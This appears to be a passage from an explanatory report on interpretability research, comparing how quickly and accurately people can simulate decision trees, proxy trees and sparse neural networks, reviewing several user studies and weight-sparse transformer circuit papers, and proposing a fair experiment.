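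The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them equally among six experiments. They excluded everyone who failed a set of practice questions and six more people who took over five minutes on one question, leaving 367. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules. Slack and colleagues had no comparable test of whether people understood the task, which may be one reason their participants were less accurate.

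Complexity affected response times much more than errors:

| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

These are averages over all three tasks, for correct answers only. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. The paper's text states that the effects of lines and output terms were significant only for food, but the values in its table indicate that they were significant only for medicines. The estimates have the same sign in both experiments, so the discrepancy doesn't change the general pattern.

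None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the extra difficulty appeared in response times because they had told people to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, people under time pressure preferred to guess rather than risk giving no answer. The same model could therefore seem slow to work through in one experiment and error-prone in another, depending on the instructions. The guessing fits the prediction that time pressure lowers accuracy, although the pilots don't show whether the effect would be larger for a network than for a tree.

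#### The cost of naming a concept

The most relevant result for networks is that intermediate concepts took people extra time. Suppose a hospital defines "unwell" as having a heart rate above 110 and a temperature above 38.5 °C, and has a rule for patients who are "unwell" and over 75. To use the rule, a nurse has to work out whether the patient is unwell, remember the answer and return to the rule. The alternative is to write both conditions into the rule.

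People were 13 seconds faster in the medicine task and 8 seconds faster in the food task when the conditions were written into the rules than when they were defined separately as named concepts. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, because named concepts would make the rules shorter. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to work through one long line instead of two short ones.

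A hidden unit causes a similar interruption, because a person has to work out its value and then find where it belongs in the next layer. Someone following an ordinary decision tree never has to return to an earlier result. The finding therefore supports the idea that trees have an advantage beyond avoiding multiplication.

The concepts in this experiment were new to the participants, and familiar ones might help. Lage and colleagues cite 2016 work by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes reduced simulation time. A sparse network whose units have clear meanings might also be faster to simulate.

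With decision sets, questions about a changed fact took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than finding a recommendation. Slack and colleagues found instead that changed inputs took much less time. Their participants had already simulated the same model and could see their work, whereas people using the decision sets had a new alien and a new set of rules for each question. The time a "what if" question takes therefore depends heavily on whether the person has just simulated the original case.

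### No times for networks with an L1 penalty

None of these experiments timed people on a network trained with an L1 penalty. Slack and colleagues trained their networks with the standard settings of a common software package, and the few zero weights on the printed worksheet came from ordinary training or from rounding to two decimal places. The worksheet kept a line for every zero weight, so people still had to read "b × 0" and write down the result.

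Removing those lines and the unit whose incoming weights are all zero would turn it into a small sparse network. Counted as before, the operations would drop from 43 to 32. If a person got 98% of operations right, the chance of making no slips would rise from 42% to 52%, while correct answers, including guesses, would rise only from 71% to 76%. Sparsity should therefore help, but an experiment that recorded only yes-or-no answers could easily miss the improvement.

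These experiments left several other predictions untested. None compared people with and without notes on the same network, or people who finished each layer with people who kept a running total. They also don't show how often people reached the right output after a mistake in the working. Slack and colleagues' survey recorded what people wrote in the boxes, since it showed them their calculations again with the changed input. If the data the researchers put online include those entries, they could show how many of the 556 people with the right answer for the network had actually calculated it.

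## What simulation time does and does not measure

An experiment that timed people on small L1 networks would fill an obvious gap. But even if people followed the proxy trees of tree-regularised networks much faster, this would not by itself show that they understood the networks better. The argument from short paths to understanding has four premises:

1. If a model is easier to simulate, people work out its output faster and more accurately.
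2. People take less time on a tree when its paths are shorter.
3. Someone who steps through a network's proxy tree has in effect stepped through the network.
4. People understand a model better when it is easier to simulate.

Wu and colleagues measured path length and concluded that their networks were easier to simulate. That conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about understanding, but most reasons for wanting a simulatable network depend on that premise.

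### Time and accuracy as signs of ease

People can trade accuracy for speed, so a researcher has to look at both, but some ways of combining them reward guessing. Suppose one person guesses a network's yes-or-no output in 2 seconds and is right half the time, while another works it out in 50 seconds and is right 82% of the time. Dividing time by accuracy gives 4 seconds per right answer for the guesser and 61 seconds for the other person.

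Correcting for guesses, as with Slack and colleagues' results, avoids this problem. If both outputs are equally common, someone who answers correctly in a share *a* of attempts has successfully simulated the model in a share 2*a* − 1 of them. That share is 0 for the guesser and 0.64 for the other person, who therefore needed about 78 seconds per successful simulation.

A researcher can also make guessing harder by giving each end point of a tree an arbitrary two-digit code and having people type the code instead of clicking "yes" or "no". A guess will then almost never be right. People simulating a network could type the first two digits of its final total, so that entering the answer would take about as long in both conditions.

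Calculators, page layout and practice can all change the simulation time even when the model stays the same. The unnecessary last formula on Slack and colleagues' worksheets may have had this effect. Practice may matter less, at least for trees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) had one person take the same quiz about a tree ten times, and the average response time fell by only about 2 seconds. But that was only one person, and people who have never computed a weighted sum by hand may improve much more on a network.

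These are mostly problems with how to run the test. If people use the same tools and follow the same instructions, a large difference in time and accuracy is good evidence that one model is easier to simulate. But no model has a single simulation time, so a figure like "50 seconds" means little unless the researcher also reports who the people were and whether they had paper.

### Choosing trees by people's response times

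Piltaver and colleagues showed the effect of path length by keeping other properties of the trees the same. Choosing between two real trees is harder because they may also differ in how many features they use and how many questions they contain.

Lage and colleagues avoided picking a measure in advance by putting people's response times into the model selection. Their method, which they published a year before the decision-set experiments, works like this:

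1. Train hundreds of trees with different settings and keep those that reach a set accuracy.
2. Show people one of the trees with a list of feature values, ask for the tree's output, and average the response times over eight questions.
3. Predict the response times for the untested trees from their similarity to the tested ones.
4. Test the tree that looks most promising, giving extra credit to trees whose times are still very uncertain, and repeat.

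The participants were machine-learning researchers, nine for a dataset of mushrooms and seven for census data on income. Over ten rounds, their response times fell to about the same level as for the best trees found using computed measures. Lage and colleagues then compared the chosen trees on four computed measures they had not used in the selection. The method had chosen a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data.

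Average path length would therefore have been a good guide for one dataset and a worse one for the other. The differences in response time were not statistically significant with so few participants, so this is only weak evidence that the best measure varies between datasets.

The layout may explain the census result. Lage and colleagues listed only the features that appeared in the tree, so a tree with fewer features gave people a shorter list to search. Path length doesn't account for the time people spend looking for a value. Dropping a feature from the tree would help less on a medical record that lists every measurement.

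An early pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk seems to give more direct evidence against an effect of path length on simulation time, but it doesn't rule out an effect. The 33 people given a tree with medium average path length took a mean of 31.6 seconds per question, and the 24 given a tree with high average path length took 30.9 seconds. The median was higher for the tree with longer paths, as expected, at 30.3 seconds compared with 26.9. Each group saw a different tree, and times varied a great deal between people. Given the standard errors, longer paths could have added up to about 7 seconds per question without the pilot detecting it.

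Lage and colleagues timed people only on trees. For neural networks, they used computed measures instead of timing people, and applied those measures to small trees fitted around individual inputs. So their work, too, doesn't measure how long people take to step through a network's own calculations.

### When a proxy tree stands in for the network

Someone using a proxy tree to work out a network's output can go wrong in two ways. They can make a mistake on the tree, or they can correctly follow a tree that disagrees with the network. Let *p* be the chance that the person gives the tree's output, and *f* the tree's fidelity. With a yes-or-no output, the person agrees with the network if neither error happens or if both do, because two reversals cancel out. If the errors are independent:

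agreement = *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

Slack and colleagues' participants were right 77% of the time with trees, and the tree's fidelity to the network on Wu and colleagues' synthetic task was about 0.88. With these values, the agreement between people's answers and the network's output is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. The 0.03 comes from people who misread the tree and matched the network's output by luck.

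| Person's accuracy on the tree | Fidelity 0.81 | Fidelity 0.88 | Fidelity 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 97.6% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Someone who reads a proxy tree perfectly will match the network only as often as the tree does. But an imperfect proxy may still be better than working through the network itself. Slack and colleagues' participants got the network's output right only 60% of the time when they used its own calculations. If they could read a proxy tree as accurately as they read the other trees, they would have done better with any proxy whose fidelity was above about 0.7.

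The errors may not be independent. People probably slip more often on long paths, and the tree may also disagree with the network more often there. If *q* is the share of inputs on which both errors happen, people's agreement with the network is *p* + *f* − 1 + 2*q*. With an accuracy of 0.77 and a fidelity of 0.88, agreement could range from 0.65 to 0.89. The highest figure would be misleading, because people would match the network on every input where the tree was wrong, but only by misreading the tree. A researcher therefore needs to record agreement with the tree as well as with the network.

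Fidelity can also be high for a trivial reason. If a network's output is "no call" for 90 patients in 100, a tree that has no questions and always outputs "no call" has a fidelity of 0.90. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero for this tree.

#### Inputs on which the tree and the network disagree

Suppose a hospital uses a proxy tree with a fidelity of 0.88 to explain its network's decisions, so the two disagree on 12 decisions in 100. If a harmful decision is one of those 12, the tree can't explain what went wrong, because it describes a calculation that would have led to the opposite decision. The investigators then have only the network's weights to examine.

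A defender of tree regularisation could argue that the penalty steers training towards networks with simpler boundaries, which should be easier to inspect by any method. The tree was only meant as a rough guide to these networks, on this argument, and not as an explanation of every decision. This may be true, but then stepping through the tree does not count as stepping through the network, and the time people take on the tree is weak evidence of how easy the network is to inspect.

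Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021, about disagreements between the tree and the network, that in some sense "a fidelity of 1 is undesirable", because they hoped the network could handle examples that a simulatable tree would struggle with. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since a hospital could discard the network and use the tree if the two always agreed. In their experiments, trees trained directly on the data were less accurate than tree-regularised networks, which is a good reason to keep the network.

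However, the network can be more accurate than its proxy tree only on inputs where the two disagree, and on those inputs a person using the tree gets the network's output wrong. The more the network improves on the tree, the less a person can rely on the tree to simulate it. Where the two predict about equally well, as they did for one critical-care outcome under strong regularisation, the hospital may not need the network.

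For images, the tree and the network use different inputs. Wu and colleagues trained networks on the pixels of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fitted the proxy trees to the average values of rectangular blocks of pixels, because people could not simulate a tree with questions about single pixels. Someone following such a tree might often predict the network's output, but would use different numbers at every step.

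### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who can simulate a model are also better at noticing its mistakes. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw a "clear" model, with its weights, and others saw a "black box", with only its predictions.

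The researchers chose apartments where the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, people guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

| Presentation | Average error in guessing the model's prediction |
|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 |
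| Black box, two features | $206,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 |

As expected, people simulated the clear two-feature model best. They did worst with the clear eight-feature model, even though people with black boxes saw no weights. Showing people all the weights can make simulation harder if there are too many. Many people can't have done the full calculation even with two features. The researchers rounded the model's predictions to the nearest $100,000, so an exact calculation would have been within $50,000 of the rounded figure.

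The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw a clear model stayed closer to this prediction than people who saw a black box, so they corrected less of the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

Two later experiments point to something other than simulating a model as the reason people trust it too much. In one, people estimated the price before they saw the model, and those with clear models did not correct its mistakes any less. In the other, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but people with clear models again corrected its mistakes less, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Simulating the model therefore can't be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues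 suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed people and kept them from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

The experiments are strong evidence that a presentation can help people predict a model's output without helping them catch its mistakes, but they don't show that simulation is useless for finding those mistakes. Someone who calculated the price of this apartment step by step, with instructions to question each step, would see $1,050,000 for bathrooms alone.

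People can also understand something important about a model without simulating it. One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted determines whether the model closes a list in computer code with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted, without calculating an output for any particular list, that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake when they tested it on long lists.

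### Simulation as a minimum requirement

A simulation test is a proxy task, meaning a simplified task that stands in for the real one (the term is unrelated to proxy trees). Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warn against relying on such tasks, or on people's opinions, to evaluate explanations. The nurse's real task is to decide whether a patient needs a doctor, and working out the model's output is at most part of that. Opinions can mislead too. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones, although the shorter trees were presumably quicker to follow.

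The test is easier to defend as a minimum requirement. Wu and colleagues argue that a simulatable model would let clinicians see how changing an input affects the output and compare each step with their medical knowledge. A clinician who can't get from the input to the output can't reliably do either by hand.

On this view, a researcher learns more from failure than from success. If most people can't reproduce a model's output with paper and plenty of time, the model isn't simulatable for them, however short its proxy tree or few its weights. People who succeed can follow the steps, but they may still not know why the steps make sense or when the model will be wrong.

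Someone who wants to check a particular output by hand, as the defence lawyer in Slack and colleagues' example needs to do with a client's risk score, must be able to simulate the model. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists shows that not every kind of understanding requires simulation.

### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

Claims about sparse networks have become more ambitious since Wu and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the company trained models "to think in simpler, more traceable steps". These models are the weight-sparse versions of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that Gao and colleagues studied. The evidence that people can follow such models is mainly the size of their circuits and descriptions of their parts, and none of it comes from timing people or scoring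 their answers.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of connections in a circuit, averaged over 20 simple coding tasks. They themselves interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks that looked simple, and they suggest developing a better measure than circuit size.

A small circuit can take a long time to simulate, because a transformer reuses the same connections for each token (the word or symbol at one position). The simplified circuit for closing lists has only four connections, but if the text so far has 200 tokens, a person has to add up 200 values to calculate the average. The number of connections is therefore closer to Lipton's measure of a model's total size than to the computation needed for one prediction.

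Later work has mostly used computed measures as well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* uses a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters, then checks the rule on new text. On the strictest version of this test, about 15% and 10% of nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The method doesn't require a person to read a rule or predict anything from it.

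*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons as human-readable, but the circuit's faithfulness and completeness scores don't depend on whether a reader can follow it. When a hungry character in a story goes looking for something to do, the circuit leads the model to predict a word such as "eat". Its faithfulness, which measures how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, is 0.95 out of 1. Its completeness, which measures how well the model does without the circuit, is 0.2, where 0 would be perfect.

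A circuit can also have few weights without having few nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image-recognition transformer and looked for small sets of nodes that could reproduce its decisions about one class of image. In the original model, such a circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average. Circuits in the 70% and 90% pruned models had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. A person simulating one would do fewer multiplications but still have to work out more than 11,000 intermediate results. Zhang pruned a model that was already trained, while Gao and colleagues kept theirs sparse during training, so the two findings are compatible.

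#### Circuits that don't match the model

Like a proxy tree, a circuit can be easy to read and still differ from the model it represents. Drori (2026) confirmed in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested whether the circuits worked the same way as the full models.

In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori extracted the circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On sentences in which they had the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits probably chose the opposite of the second person's gender, which works only when the genders differ. Someone who stepped through one of them without error would still be wrong about the full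 model on most same-gender sentences.

Drori also made up a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The same method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Drori concludes that the method for extracting circuits is flawed, but leaves open whether training sparse models is a good idea.

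### A fair test of the two penalties

To compare tree regularisation with an L1 penalty fairly, a researcher would need to time people on the networks' own calculations as well as on their proxy trees:

| | Network's own calculations | Proxy tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree-regularised network** | Weighted sums with few or no zero weights | Short path |
| **L1 network** | Weighted sums with many terms removed | Probably a longer path |

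Half the participants would have paper and the other half would not, which makes eight conditions. Nobody would have a calculator. The details matter because many of them could favour one side:

- **Networks:** Both kinds should start from the same small design, such as five inputs and three hidden units. The researcher should set the L1 network's smallest weights to exactly zero, check its accuracy again and leave those terms off the worksheet.
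- **Predictive accuracy:** The two networks should predict new cases about equally well. Otherwise, a strong penalty could win by producing a network that gives the same output for everyone.
- **Datasets:** There should be several networks of each kind, some with boundaries parallel to the axes and some with slanted ones, so that the data favour neither trees nor weighted sums.
- **Inputs:** Half should lead to "yes". The researcher should keep inputs on which a proxy tree and its network disagree, and recalculate fidelity for the inputs in the test.
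- **Instructions:** People should put accuracy before speed and answer practice questions first. The worksheet should end with "answer yes if the total is above zero".

Each person should use all four combinations of network and format, in random order and with different feature names each time. Lage and colleagues found that testing the same people on every model greatly reduced the variation in response times. In their pilot with separate groups, the standard deviation was roughly 15 seconds, so detecting a difference of 5 seconds would take about 140 people in each group.

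The main scores would be the time for each attempt and whether the person's answer matched the network's. For people using a proxy tree, the researcher should also record whether their answer matched the tree's output, to separate human mistakes from cases where the tree's output differs from the network's.

For people working without paper, the earlier calculations predict 98.5% accuracy on a path of three questions and 82% on the 22-operation network, including lucky guesses. If the tree were a proxy for such a network with a fidelity of 0.88, people using it would agree with the network 87% of the time, which is fairly close to the 82% for people stepping through the network itself. Detecting that difference would take about 800 answers in each condition, and more if each person's answers tend to be alike.

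Letting people use paper could reverse which method is more accurate. If writing down intermediate results raised their accuracy on the network's own calculations from 82% to 95%, they would do better with those than with the proxy tree, which can't give more than 88% agreement with the network except by luck. The tree would probably still be several times faster.

### What each outcome would show

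| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| People are faster with the tree-regularised network's proxy than with the L1 network's proxy, and agree with the network at least as often | The original claim is true of people, as a claim about proxy trees |
| People take about as long with either proxy | The difference in path length is too small to matter, or something else about the trees cancels it out |
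| People are faster with the tree-regularised network's proxy than with the L1 network's own calculations, and agree at least as often | A small tree is the better way to work out a network's output by hand, even when the alternative is a small sparse network |
| People are faster with that proxy but agree less often | The better choice depends on how much a wrong answer costs |
| People do better with the L1 network's own calculations than with the tree-regularised network's | The L1 penalty makes the network itself easier to simulate |
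| Paper greatly narrows the gap between the networks' own calculations and the proxy trees | Much of the gap comes from limits on working memory |
| Paper makes little difference | The gap comes mainly from the arithmetic and the number of steps |

Several of these outcomes could occur together. Tree regularisation leaves the weights in place, so people will probably simulate the L1 network's own calculations better than the tree-regularised network's. They may simulate the tree-regularised network's proxy best of all. In that case, the L1 penalty would have made its network easier to simulate, while tree regularisation would have made its network easier to replace with something people can simulate.

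The researcher could test whether easier simulation also means better understanding by adding a second task with the same networks. After working through several inputs, people would see new cases, including a few where the network is badly wrong for a reason visible in its steps, like the price of the three-bathroom apartment. They would say which outputs they would overrule and why. If the people who simulated a network most accurately also caught the most mistakes, and people caught the most mistakes in the networks that were easiest to simulate, simulation time would be a useful sign of understanding for that kind of task.
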